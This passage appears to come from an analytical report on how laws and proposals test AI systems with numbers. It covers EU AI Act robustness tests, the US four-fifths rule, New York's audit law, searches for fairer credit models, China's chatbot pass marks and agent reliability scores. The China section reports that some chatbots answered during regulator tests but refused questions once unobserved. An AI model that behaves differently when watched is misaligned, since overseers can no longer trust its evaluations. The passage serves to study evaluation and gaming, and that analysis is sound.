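They reject fixed test sets for certification. Scientists use public benchmarks to compare methods, and a leak of test data there does limited harm. But when a certificate depends on the result, nobody can rule out that information about the test set has reached the developers, and even an engineer's memory of the images could influence the design. The test cases therefore have to be newly drawn after training. The benchmarks that Article 15 encourages would be useful for comparing methods, but a fixed public benchmark would make a poor legal test.

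Random sampling answers "robustness to what" by including disturbances as often as they occur in use. If 10% of the X-rays come from the unfamiliar scanners, the overall detection rate is:

0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.909

The software passes comfortably at 0.87, although it performs poorly for patients at the hospitals with those scanners. A sound test would therefore need to set a minimum for each important condition as well as for the average, and include enough cases of each condition.

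The company could also exclude the unfamiliar scanners from its definition. This is honest if hospitals keep to that limit, much as doctors use a drug for the conditions it was tested for. The definition then matters as much to a buyer as the score.

Deliberate attacks are harder to handle this way, because an attacker looks for the worst case rather than a random one. Nessler and colleagues regard protection against attacks as important but secondary. One of them works for TÜV Austria, a testing company that would benefit from compulsory tests, though the statistical argument doesn't depend on who makes it. The final Act requires "sufficiently representative" data but still doesn't require random sampling. Nessler and colleagues consider the phrase meaningless unless the test cases are drawn at random from a well-defined use.

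### A pass mark that depends on the claim

Governance-as-Code is an approach that turns legal requirements into checks that software can run. It offers a way to set a pass mark without choosing one number for every product. The provider declares how well its system performs, and a formula converts the declaration into a threshold:

threshold = the larger of (floor) and (claimed baseline − tolerance)

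The floor is a minimum for all systems of a kind. The tolerance is how far performance may fall below the provider's claim. With a floor of 0.85 and a tolerance of 0.05, the thresholds for the X-ray software would be:

| Claimed detection rate | Claim minus tolerance | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The formula discourages companies from exaggerating. If a company claims 0.95 for software that achieves 0.92, the software must meet a threshold of 0.90, so it would fail if its score dropped by more than 0.02 under disturbance. The formula also sets a higher threshold for a strong product than the floor alone would.

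But a company can lower the threshold by claiming less. Suppose the software detects 92% of cases under normal conditions and 86% after a hospital replaces its scanners. It fails if the company claims 0.92, which sets the threshold at 0.87, but passes if the company claims 0.88, which sets it at 0.85. A company that expects performance to drop therefore has a reason to understate its results, though it gains nothing by claiming less than 0.90, because the threshold is 0.85 for any claim up to that level.

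Buyers put some pressure on providers to claim higher accuracy. The Act requires providers to declare accuracy in the instructions for use, and a hospital comparing two products will tend to prefer the one with a declared figure of 0.92. This pressure is weak where buyers have little choice or don't read the figures. An assessor could remove the problem by measuring the baseline independently, so that the threshold would be 0.87 whatever the company claimed.

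Even a small tolerance can allow a large rise in errors when the score is high. Software with a detection rate of 0.92 misses 8 cases in 100, but at the threshold of 0.87 it misses 13, over 60% more. The floor of 0.85 also does not follow from the formula. Somebody still has to decide how many missed cases are acceptable, as in the risk analysis that Nessler and colleagues call for.

### When an updated system needs a new assessment

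Companies update software often, and a test of one version may be poor evidence about the next. The Act requires a provider to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is either a change in the system's intended purpose or a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects whether the system meets the requirements. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider determined and documented beforehand don't count as substantial modifications.

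Deciding whether a change affects compliance is difficult when the requirement is an "appropriate level" of robustness. One proposal is to calculate a trustworthiness score before and after each update and to reassess the system if the score falls too far. Suppose a provider averages three measures and the trigger is a fall of 0.03:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate at the original hospital | 0.90 | 0.95 |
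| Detection rate with new scanners | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Women's detection rate ÷ men's | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The average falls by only 0.01, so the update goes ahead without a new assessment, even though the software now misses 20 in 100 cases with new scanners, up from 12. With a separate trigger for each measure, this increase would prompt a new assessment.

The comparison also needs a fixed baseline. If each update lowers the score by 0.02 and the provider compares it only with the previous version, five updates can lower the score by 0.10 without reaching the trigger. Comparing each version with the last one assessed would activate the trigger at the second update. Running both versions on the same fresh X-rays makes the measured difference more precise, as Upstart's direct comparison of two credit models did.

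No such score can replace the legal definition. If the company starts marketing its tuberculosis software for lung cancer, the purpose has changed and the software needs a new assessment, even if every number stays the same. A score is more useful for prompting a review than for showing that a provider can skip one.

Under the European Union's 2026 regulation, a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new rules apply can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. If the company sells its first copy of the X-ray software in July 2028, it can go on selling identical copies after the rules take effect that August, although the law on medical devices still applies. It then has a reason to put off an update that would make the software work with more scanners, because the update could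 bring the whole product under the new rules.

### Two assumptions about metrics

According to Roth and colleagues, the Act assumes that each requirement has an accurate metric and that adapting a system to meet a requirement does no harm. Their survey of specification overfitting found that few researchers check thoroughly for side effects.

In the X-ray example, whether the software was robust depended on the disturbance and the measure, which is a problem for the idea of an accurate metric. Some properties are also impossible to measure without the right data. A company can't compare detection rates between ethnic groups if it doesn't know which patients belong to them. The 2026 regulation helps by letting a wider range of companies use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, provided that they can't do so with other data, including synthetic data, and that they delete the sensitive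 data afterwards.

There is good evidence that adapting a system can do harm. Research that Tamponi and colleagues review shows a trade-off between accuracy on normal data and resistance to attacks, though the trade-off is milder in some network designs. Batch normalisation, a common training technique, improves accuracy but makes some networks easier to attack. A company that tunes its software to pass an attack test could therefore cause it to miss more cases in ordinary use.

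The Act's defenders can reply that lawmakers did not assume accurate metrics already existed, since Article 15 tells the Commission to encourage the development of measurement methods. Lawmakers also anticipated that meeting one requirement could interfere with another, since Article 9 requires providers to consider how the requirements interact and to strike an appropriate balance among them. Vague terms also let the law fit different uses and keep up with changing techniques. If the Act had named a noise test in 2024, the test would have suited some systems and been irrelevant to others, and changing it would have required new legislation.

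This reply is largely convincing about the text of the Act. The Act's vagueness even gives some protection against gaming, because an authority can object that a company that raised its score through a trick has not achieved an "appropriate" level of robustness. But it also makes it hard for an honest company to know when it has done enough, and for an authority to prove that another company has done too little. Harmonised standards will give both more certainty by bringing back specific tests, but this will also bring back the assumptions that Roth and colleagues describe. A standard that offers several tests and requires providers to report side effects would depend less on those assumptions than a standard with a single score.

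Defenders can also point out that high-risk systems have safeguards besides tests. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, design it so that people can oversee and override it, and monitor its performance after sale. These duties could catch failures that a test misses, but how well they do so depends on how they are carried out. For example, a radiologist who reads only the X-rays that the software flags can correct false alarms but will never see the cases it missed. If she reads every X-ray, she can find those cases, though she may look less closely at X-rays that the software has cleared.

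Monitoring faces the same difficulty. If one patient in 100 has tuberculosis and the software's detection rate is 0.92, about 1 in 1,000 of the X-rays it clears will be a missed case. If new scanners lower the rate to 0.81, about 2 in 1,000 will be. Radiologists would have to re-read thousands of cleared X-rays to notice the difference. Records of patients who turn out to have tuberculosis months later would be a cheaper but slower source of evidence. Providers will have to work out their monitoring plans largely for themselves, because the 2026 regulation dropped the Commission's power to impose a standard template. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

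## Laws that test for discrimination or content safety with numbers

The EU's AI Act lets standards bodies and companies choose the metric and pass mark, but other rules specify the number. US agencies have compared groups' selection rates since the 1970s, New York City requires employers to publish the comparison, and China sets minimum scores for chatbots that serve the public.

### The four-fifths guideline

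The adverse impact ratio that Upstart's monitor used comes from US employment law. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under these guidelines, agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four fifths of the highest rate for any group.

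Suppose an employer accepts 16 of 40 applicants from one group and 15 of 50 from another:

(15 ÷ 50) ÷ (16 ÷ 40) = 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75

The employer's ratio is below 0.80, but changing one hiring decision would raise it to 0.80. If the employer accepts one more applicant from the second group, the ratio becomes 0.32 ÷ 0.40 = 0.80. If it rejects one more from the first group instead, the ratio becomes 0.30 ÷ 0.375 = 0.80. The ratio is therefore the same whether the employer hires one more person or one fewer.

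With so few applicants, the original gap could easily be luck. If both groups had the same underlying chance of acceptance, a gap at least this wide would appear about a third of the time. If a very large employer accepts 40% of 40,000 applicants from one group and 34% of 50,000 from another, the ratio is 0.85, which is above four fifths, but the second group has 3,000 fewer successful applicants than it would at the first group's rate. Under the guidelines, a low ratio may not count against an employer if it is based on small numbers, and a ratio above four fifths may still count if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

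The result also depends on what the employer counts. If a background check clears 98% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio of pass rates is 0.98, yet members of the second group are twice as likely to fail. If a process has three stages, each with a ratio of 0.85, the overall ratio is 0.61, so testing each stage alone would miss the overall disparity.

None of these figures shows whether the employer chose people for good reasons, which is why US law treats four fifths as a rule of thumb and not as a definition of discrimination. The Supreme Court established this kind of claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), about a company that required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Justice Department's account of the law, in the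 Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), divides a claim into three steps:

- The person suing shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
- The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
- The person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity.

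The ratio is evidence for the first step only, so an employer with a ratio of 0.60 can still win at the second step, and one with a ratio of 0.85 can still lose at the third.

### Published ratios without a pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, uses the ratio differently. It covers software that scores or classifies candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, then divides each group's rate by the highest one.

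Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.50 has complied, though it has also given potential plaintiffs evidence for a federal claim.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This can differ greatly from the share that gets an interview. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 260 men and 240 women score above the median. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 50, and 35 of those are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.43.

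Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for audits and notices from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. They could not conclude that the rest were breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion over whether it applies to them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that decides its recruiters merely consider the score alongside a CV need not publish anything or explain why it hasn't.

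Wright and colleagues suggest that this discretion may also explain why nearly all the ratios the investigators found were above 0.80. Suppose 100 employers use scoring tools, and 30 of them have a ratio below 0.80. If half of the other 70 publish their audits and none of the 30 do, the public will see 35 audits, none with a ratio below 0.80. Those audits could all be accurate and still give a false picture of hiring in the city.

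New York's State Comptroller examined enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints, and it received two between July 2023 and June 2025. Few applicants know that software has scored them, and those who tried to complain could have had trouble, because three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right place. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

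Fines can reach $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. But an employer with a bad ratio has to choose between risking a fine that the city is unlikely to impose and publishing evidence that a rejected applicant could use in court.

### A legal duty to look for a fairer model

An employer can't tell from a published ratio what to do about a gap. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring companies in employment, credit and housing to search for a model that does the same job with a smaller disparity, and to use it if they find one.

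Their argument starts from model multiplicity, the fact that many different models can predict equally well. Unless a model is perfect, it makes mistakes, and another model can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for loans and 30 of each would repay:

| | Men approved | Women approved | Adverse impact ratio | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
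| Model 1 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 80 of 100 |
| Model 2 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 80 of 100 |

Model 1 approves ten men who will default and rejects ten women who would repay. Model 2 makes five mistakes of each kind in each group. With both models, the lender makes ten bad loans and loses ten good customers, so it has no financial reason to prefer Model 1. But because the models are equally accurate, a developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to choose Model 2 and may never notice that it exists.

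Black and colleagues conclude that a company can hardly call a model "necessary" if it could easily have found an equally accurate one with less disparity. They would therefore shift part of the burden of proof to the company. The person suing now usually has to produce the alternative, but under the proposal the company would have to show at the second step that it made a reasonable search for one before it started using the model.

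There is some precedent for a duty to search for less discriminatory alternatives. A federal appeals court held in 1971 that an employer proves business necessity only if no acceptable alternative would work as well with less racial impact, and the 1978 guidelines expected employers to look for alternatives when they validated a test. But in 1991 Congress put the burden of showing an alternative on the person suing. The US housing department did the same in 2013, arguing that neither side should have to prove a negative. A duty to make a reasonable search partly answers this objection, because a company can document what it tried without proving that nothing better exists.

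The practical case for the proposal is stronger. A rejected applicant rarely has the training data, software or money to build a rival credit model, while the lender's developers already train and compare many models. Black and colleagues consider it practically trivial to add a disparity measure to hyperparameter tuning. A legal duty to do so would make the measure an objective of the search. At Upstart, the monitor tested every subset of the model's inputs as well as different hyperparameters. This took most of two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend an alternative.

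A company would need procedures for obtaining or inferring demographic data, measuring disparities before and after launch, searching for alternatives and deciding when to adopt one. It would also have to record why it stopped searching. Black and colleagues expect companies to make any change that pays for itself, such as collecting extra data when the gain in accuracy is worth more than the data costs, and to follow methods that independent research supports. They expect more of a company whose model has a larger disparity.

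The paper acknowledges that its proposal has technical limits. A very accurate model has few mistakes to redistribute, and a large improvement is not guaranteed. A company could also define good performance so narrowly that no alternative qualifies. Requiring the same accuracy, the same rate of false approvals and the same profit in every region, for example, would rule out more candidates with each condition. Courts would therefore have to examine the company's definition of performance as well as its search for alternatives.

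*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies compare whole families of models, such as decision trees and logistic regression, before tuning any one of them. It presents this as a minimum step that companies with few resources can manage. It also warns against judging the candidates by fairness metrics alone, partly because mortgage data reflect decades of exclusion from housing and credit.

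### A perfect score on past data

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows why a court that relies on existing data cannot define a less discriminatory algorithm simply as one that is at least as accurate as the original and has a smaller gap in selection rates.

A lender might build its model on past borrowers and then use it on new applicants. The court can measure accuracy on the past borrowers because it knows who repaid. It can't do so for the new applicants, because loans take years to repay and rejected applicants never get the chance, but it can measure the gap in approval rates among them. Someone who sues the lender could then propose a rule that approves every past borrower who repaid, rejects every one who defaulted, and approves all the new applicants. As long as no two applicants are identical, this rule has perfect accuracy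 on the old data and no gap on the new data, but it is useless because it contains no information about anyone else.

A judge would reject this rule, but it cannot be sharply distinguished from ordinary machine learning. A nearest-neighbour model, which assigns each person the outcome of the most similar person on record, also gets a perfect score on its training data. To avoid being misled by such scores, developers test models on data they have held back from training. In a lawsuit, the other side may already have seen all the available data, leaving none for such a test.

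Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as an alternative that a court should reasonably expect to be at least as accurate on future applicants and to have a significantly smaller gap between groups. A court can't judge this from measurements alone. If the lender used a simple model because it had little data, and its opponent offers a huge neural network that scores better on every measure, the court still has to ask whether the network's results will hold for new applicants.

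Hindsight is another difficulty. Suppose a lender finds two models that perform the same in every test and picks one arbitrarily. After a year, the applications it has received suggest that the other model would have had a smaller gap. This is a good reason to switch models, but not to find the lender at fault, since it could not have known this when it chose. Laufer and colleagues recommend judging past conduct on the data available before launch, and leave open how far courts should use later data to order a change.

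They also examine two defences that companies might raise. One is that a smaller gap always costs accuracy. Let the value of a model to a lender be:

U = share of good applicants approved − λ × share of bad applicants approved

where λ is how heavily the lender counts wrong approvals. Then a model with no gap and at least the same value exists whenever U is at or below a threshold:

U* = 1 − (the smaller of n₁ ÷ n₊ and λ × n₂ ÷ n₋) × (difference in repayment rates)

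Here n₁ is the size of the group that repays more often, n₂ the size of the other group, n₊ the number of applicants who would repay and n₋ the number who would default. For the earlier two groups of 100, which have repayment rates of 80% and 60%, the threshold at λ = 1 is 1 − (100 ÷ 140) × 0.20 = 0.86. A lender reaches it by rejecting 20 good applicants from the first group and deciding every other application correctly. A more realistic model that approves 85% of good applicants and 25% of bad ones has a value of 0.60, which is below the threshold, so the trade-off does not justify its gap.

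However, the theorem assumes that someone already knows who will repay. It shows that a suitable set of decisions exists, but not that any model could learn to make them from the lender's data. It refutes the claim that no fairer alternative is mathematically possible, which is a weak claim.

The other defence, that the search is too hard, fails when the company has full information about the population and the law counts only a significant improvement. Finding the model with the smallest gap is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. But with full information, the company can efficiently get as close to the smallest gap as it likes.

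A simple search often works in practice. On US census income data, Laufer and colleagues retrained a model between 2 and 100 times on random resamples of the training data and chose the version with the smallest gap on separate data. As the number of versions grew, the chosen version's gap on fresh test data shrank, and its performance did not get worse. But they became less likely to pick the best version, because more versions also meant more whose gap on the selection data was small by chance.

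### When to stop searching

Critics of the proposed duty to search for less discriminatory algorithms have complained that nobody has said how much searching is enough, since a company could keep retraining forever. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) offers a stopping rule for the simplest kind of search, in which a company repeats a randomised training procedure and keeps the acceptable model with the smallest gap between groups.

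The company first decides what it costs to train one more model and what a reduction in the gap is worth. If training costs $10 and it values each percentage point at $10,000, another model is worth training as long as it can expect an improvement of more than 0.001 points. It doesn't know what the next model will look like, but it can calculate an upper bound:

expected improvement ≤ (largest possible improvement) × (chance that the next model is better)

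Without further assumptions, the largest possible improvement is the whole of the remaining gap. For the chance of a better model, the paper proves a bound that depends only on the number of models trained so far, t, and the accepted risk of error, δ:

1 − ((t − 1) ÷ δ + 1)^(−1 ÷ (t − 1))

With a 5% risk of error and a smallest gap so far of 10 percentage points, the bounds are:

| Models trained | Chance that the next is better, at most | Expected improvement, at most |
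|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 4.4 points |
| 100 | 7.4% | 0.74 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.10 points |

If nobody looked at the results until the end, the chance that the 101st model beat all of the previous 100 would be about 1%. The bound is higher because it has to hold whenever the company chooses to stop, including after an unlucky run. With limited test data, the guarantee also needs an assumption about how much the scores of models that looked good by luck drop on new data.

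The experiments covered census income, employment and mortgage data. Gaps in selection rates often varied by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than five percentage points. After about 60 models, training another reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. The stopping rule was cautious and typically continued for tens of models longer. Training about four million models cost roughly $165, but each used a small sample. Hays and colleagues caution that a real lender has far more data, which makes each model more expensive and probably makes the models more alike.

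The rule covers only the company's chosen way of searching. A company that always uses the same inputs and the same type of model may find that its models barely differ and correctly show that further retraining is pointless, but an input it never considered might make a fairer model possible. It could also stop early by placing a low value on reducing the gap. This second problem is easier to detect, because an auditor can work out that value from when the company stopped. Hays and colleagues regard their test as one part of a larger judgement about whether the search was reasonable, and a court that treated it as the whole judgement would reward narrow searches.

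### US enforcement in late 2026

The duty would extend a doctrine that the federal government has meanwhile turned against. In its opinion of 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional, objecting that they push employers towards decisions based on race. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for keeping the results.

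The worry is reasonable, because the employer in the opening example could reach four fifths by turning away one more person from the more successful group. But the guidelines don't require this. The opinion itself quotes them as calling a selection procedure with an adverse impact discriminatory "unless the procedure has been validated", so an employer can keep a test with any ratio if it can show that the test works. The dispute is largely about how hard it should be to show this.

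On the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, an employer can defend a practice by showing only that it is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The person suing must prove that this practice in particular caused the disparity, and must produce specific evidence of an equally effective alternative. According to the Justice Department, employers can therefore use aptitude tests, criminal-background checks and SAT scores without risking liability merely because groups' results differ. Almost any hiring model that predicts performance better than chance would presumably meet this standard too.

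This leaves the legal status of searching for less discriminatory algorithms unclear. The opinion still lets someone win by producing a better alternative, and model multiplicity suggests one often exists. But it also treats even race-neutral actions as intentional discrimination when their purpose is to change the racial balance. An employer that chooses between two equally accurate models because one selects more Black applicants might fit that description. Black and colleagues had argued in 2024 that such a choice is lawful, because the developer compares models and makes no decision about any individual based on race. They conceded that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns. It is up to the courts to decide between these conflicting positions.

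Agencies have acted on the opinion. The federal personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its hiring rules, effective 31 July, though NT Lakis expects limited practical effects on private employers (*OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*). In July the EEOC listed rescinding the guidelines among ten planned actions (National Law Review, *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda*, 2026), and by October it had sent the proposal to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). On 8 December the commission voted 2–1 to stop collecting large companies' annual figures on their workers' race, ethnicity and sex, which it had used for six decades to look for signs of discrimination (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection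 Bureau and the Federal Trade Commission had already stepped back.

The DOJ opinion does not abolish disparate-impact doctrine, and courts need not follow it. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion does not amend the Civil Rights Act or end private and state-law claims. A rejected applicant can still sue over a hiring model but is less likely to get help from a federal agency.

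### China's pass marks for chatbots

China regulates a different property, content safety, with much more explicit numbers. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to assess its safety and file it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, explains how to carry out the assessment. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but a company that wants approval has good reason to follow it.

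TC260-003 lists 31 risks. Eight concern what it calls violations of core socialist values, such as inciting subversion or damaging the country's image, and nine concern discrimination. The others include infringing people's rights, breaking commercial rules and being too inaccurate for specialised uses such as medicine. The company builds three sets of questions and draws random samples from them:

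| Test | Questions in the set | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the 31 risks | at least 2,000 | at least 1,000 | at least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | at least 500 | at least 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | at least 500 | at least 300 | at most 5% refused |

A company also should not train a model on a source if more than 5% of the source's content is illegal or harmful. When people check a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the finished training dataset, at least 96% must be acceptable.

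A chatbot must meet the requirements in both of the last two rows of the table, so it can't pass by refusing everything. The questions it should answer cover topics such as China's political system, history and culture, which a cautious developer would be most tempted to block entirely.

Sampling error makes the pass marks inexact. With 300 forbidden questions and a pass mark of 95%, a model that would refuse 94% of such questions in the long run has a better than one in four chance of passing, and one that would refuse 96% fails about one time in seven. A model can also pass the test of its answers overall while failing completely on one risk. The 2,000 questions must include at least 50 on each kind of discrimination, so a sample of 1,000 might include only about 25 on health discrimination. A model that got all 25 wrong would lose 2.5 percentage points and could still pass, because the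 pass mark for answers is 90%.

The scores also do not measure safety in a sense that everyone would accept, since a truthful answer about a political scandal can count as unsafe and an evasive one as safe. They may be a good measure of what the Chinese government wants, but they do not measure whether a chatbot is honest.

Since companies write their own questions, they could choose ones that their filters already catch. The regulator's officials limit this by testing models themselves. *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (Financial Times, 2024) describes the process, based on interviews with people at Chinese AI companies. Officials ask each model batches of questions, many about politics and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one company said the company failed at first without a clear explanation, asked its peers for advice and spent months on adjustments. Companies removed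 problematic material from their training data and built databases of sensitive keywords.

Some of this preparation probably changed how the models behave in general, but not all of it lasted. One developer told the newspaper that models have to answer during the regulator's tests, but that nobody is watching once they are in public use. After release, some chatbots refused all questions about Xi. This account comes from a few anonymous employees and does not show how common the practice is. Still, one would expect it when a limit on refusals applies on the day of the test but a politically embarrassing answer can be penalised on any day afterwards.

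### What a fixed number buys

A Chinese developer knows before the test that its model may refuse at most 15 of 300 harmless questions, so it can plan its work, compare filters and tell its investors how close it is to the limit. A US employer with a ratio of 0.78 knows only that someone may demand a justification. It can't be sure what will count as one, because the government reinterpreted "business necessity" in June 2026 without any change in the statute, which would have been harder to do with a number.

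The employer's uncertainty has a benefit, however. With a fixed number, companies can tell exactly which shortcut will be enough, and those just below it have the strongest reason to take one. An employer that rejects a qualified man to raise its ratio to 0.80 satisfies the guideline but may well have broken the law, because it rejected him for being a man. A court can consider how the employer got its ratio, whereas a rule based only on the ratio would treat this employer the same as one that had hired another qualified woman.

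Publishing scores gives the public information that a pass mark alone does not. New York's law has employers publish scores but sets no pass mark, so rejected applicants can see how a tool treats people like them, if the employer has posted an audit. China sets pass marks but publishes only the names of approved services, so users of a chatbot can't tell how well it scored or how many attempts it needed.

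The four-fifths guideline uses a ratio to trigger a closer look. This avoids some of the problems with both low and passing scores, because a low score leads to questions instead of a penalty, and a suspicious pass can still be investigated. But it depends on someone outside the company deciding who must be measured and then following up. In New York, employers largely decided for themselves whether the law covered them, and the city rarely checked.

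## Proposals to certify, rate and reward measured trustworthiness

The four-fifths guideline and China's limits on refusals test one property at a time. Many proposals instead call for judging whether an AI system is trustworthy overall, and for basing a certificate, grade, reward or permission to sell on the result. Most of them first need a way to combine several measures.

### One number from several

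Suppose system A scores 0.90 on robustness and 0.60 on fairness, and system B scores 0.75 on both. A composite score combines such measures into one number, most simply as a weighted average.

| Rule | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.75 | 0.75 | Tie |
| 60% robustness, 40% fairness | 0.78 | 0.75 | A |
| 40% robustness, 60% fairness | 0.72 | 0.75 | B |
| At least 0.70 on each | Fails | Passes | B |

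Whoever sets the weights in a combined score decides how much extra robustness can offset unfairness, and a vendor that sets them can usually find weights that favour its own product. If each measure has a floor, like the limits in a desirability function, robustness cannot offset a fairness score below that floor, such as 0.60.

*Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) describes preference sampling, a method for users who don't know exactly what weights they want. Software draws thousands of sets of weights at random, works out which model wins under each set, and scores every model by its share of wins. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates positive numbers that add up to 1. Its parameters set the average weights and how much they vary.

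System A beats B whenever robustness has more than half the weight. With parameters of 6 for robustness and 4 for fairness, the average weights are 60% and 40%, and A wins about 75% of the draws. With parameters of 60 and 40, the average weights are the same but the draws vary less, and A wins about 98%. The score therefore reflects both what the user prefers and how sure she is, while a plain average reflects only what she prefers.

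Steinle tried the method on two sets of trustworthiness results for language models. It always produced a single winner, whereas discarding all dominated models never removed more than half of the candidates. This makes the method convenient, but doesn't show that it picks the right model. About half of the undominated models never won, even in 100 million draws, and Steinle concludes that being undominated is a poor test of trustworthiness. But some of those models may have been reasonable compromises, since some compromises never win under a weighted sum, whatever the weights.

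### A margin of error for the total

A composite score is also subject to the sampling error of its parts. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) shows how to calculate this error for the SAFE score, which combines three measures: how well a model's predictions rank the actual outcomes, how much the predictions change when features are removed, and how stable they are when the inputs are disturbed. In its simplest form, the score is the average of the three.

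The obvious shortcut is to work out each measure's error separately and combine them as if they were independent. But all three come from the same test cases, so an unusual sample can push them up or down together. Sokolov and colleagues instead draw a new sample at random from the test cases, with repeats allowed, recalculate all three measures on it, and do this 2,000 times. This shows how the errors move together. If the measures contribute equally to the total error, then:

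(correct width ÷ width assuming independence)² = 1 + (number of measures − 1) × average correlation

For a logistic regression tested on 300 German credit applicants, the correlations averaged about 0.28. The formula gives 1 + 2 × 0.28 = 1.56, so the correct interval is about 25% wider. Suppose the pass mark is 0.80, the model scores 0.84, and each measure has a standard error of 0.03. If we assume the measures are independent, the 95% interval runs from 0.806 to 0.874 and the model seems safely above the mark, but the correct interval starts at 0.798, slightly below it.

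In simulations, the joint method's 95% intervals contained the true score 94% to 97% of the time. For intervals that assumed independence, the figure ranged from 80% to almost 100%. The joint method also gives a joint confidence region, the set of combinations of the three true values that fit the data. This region is more useful than an interval for the total when each measure has its own minimum.

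None of this shows that the three measures capture trustworthiness. The interval reflects sampling variation, and a model that relies on the wrong features can still have a very narrow one. "Compliance" here is only a statistical label, and a high score doesn't establish that a lender has complied with any law.

### Scoring agents that act

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures of how dependably agents behave, in four groups. Examples from each group are:

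- **Consistency:** the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of repeated runs of a task that succeed.
- **Robustness:** accuracy on reworded instructions ÷ accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1.
- **Predictability:** 1 − the average of (stated confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
- **Safety:** 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the violations).

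An agent that succeeds in 80% of its runs on every task has a consistency of 0.36. One that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a consistency of 1. Both are 80% accurate, but users of the second can learn which tasks not to give it.

The overall score is the average of the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a separate constraint because averages hide rare, severe failures. An agent that causes the most severe grade of harm in 1% of its tasks scores 0.99 on safety. At 1,000 tasks a day, it would cause such harm ten times a day, yet including the 0.99 would raise almost any agent's average.

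They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general research tasks and simulated airline customer service. Accuracy rose a great deal over that period, but overall reliability rose only a little, and hardly at all on the research tasks. Agents coped well with failing tools, but rephrasing a request could disrupt their performance. Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates better on average, though on the research tasks it was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In customer service, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

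Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation require minimum scores before it moves an agent from a pilot to real customers. They also warn that developers could game the scores. An agent that failed every task would be perfectly consistent, and if it always predicted failure it would be perfectly predictable too, so these measures only make sense alongside accuracy. A language model judges the violations, so the scorer effects seen in safety benchmarks apply here too.

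### An auction for compliance

A pass mark gives a developer no reason to go beyond it. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose to add a contest:

1. The regulator announces a compliance threshold, a deadline and a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval.
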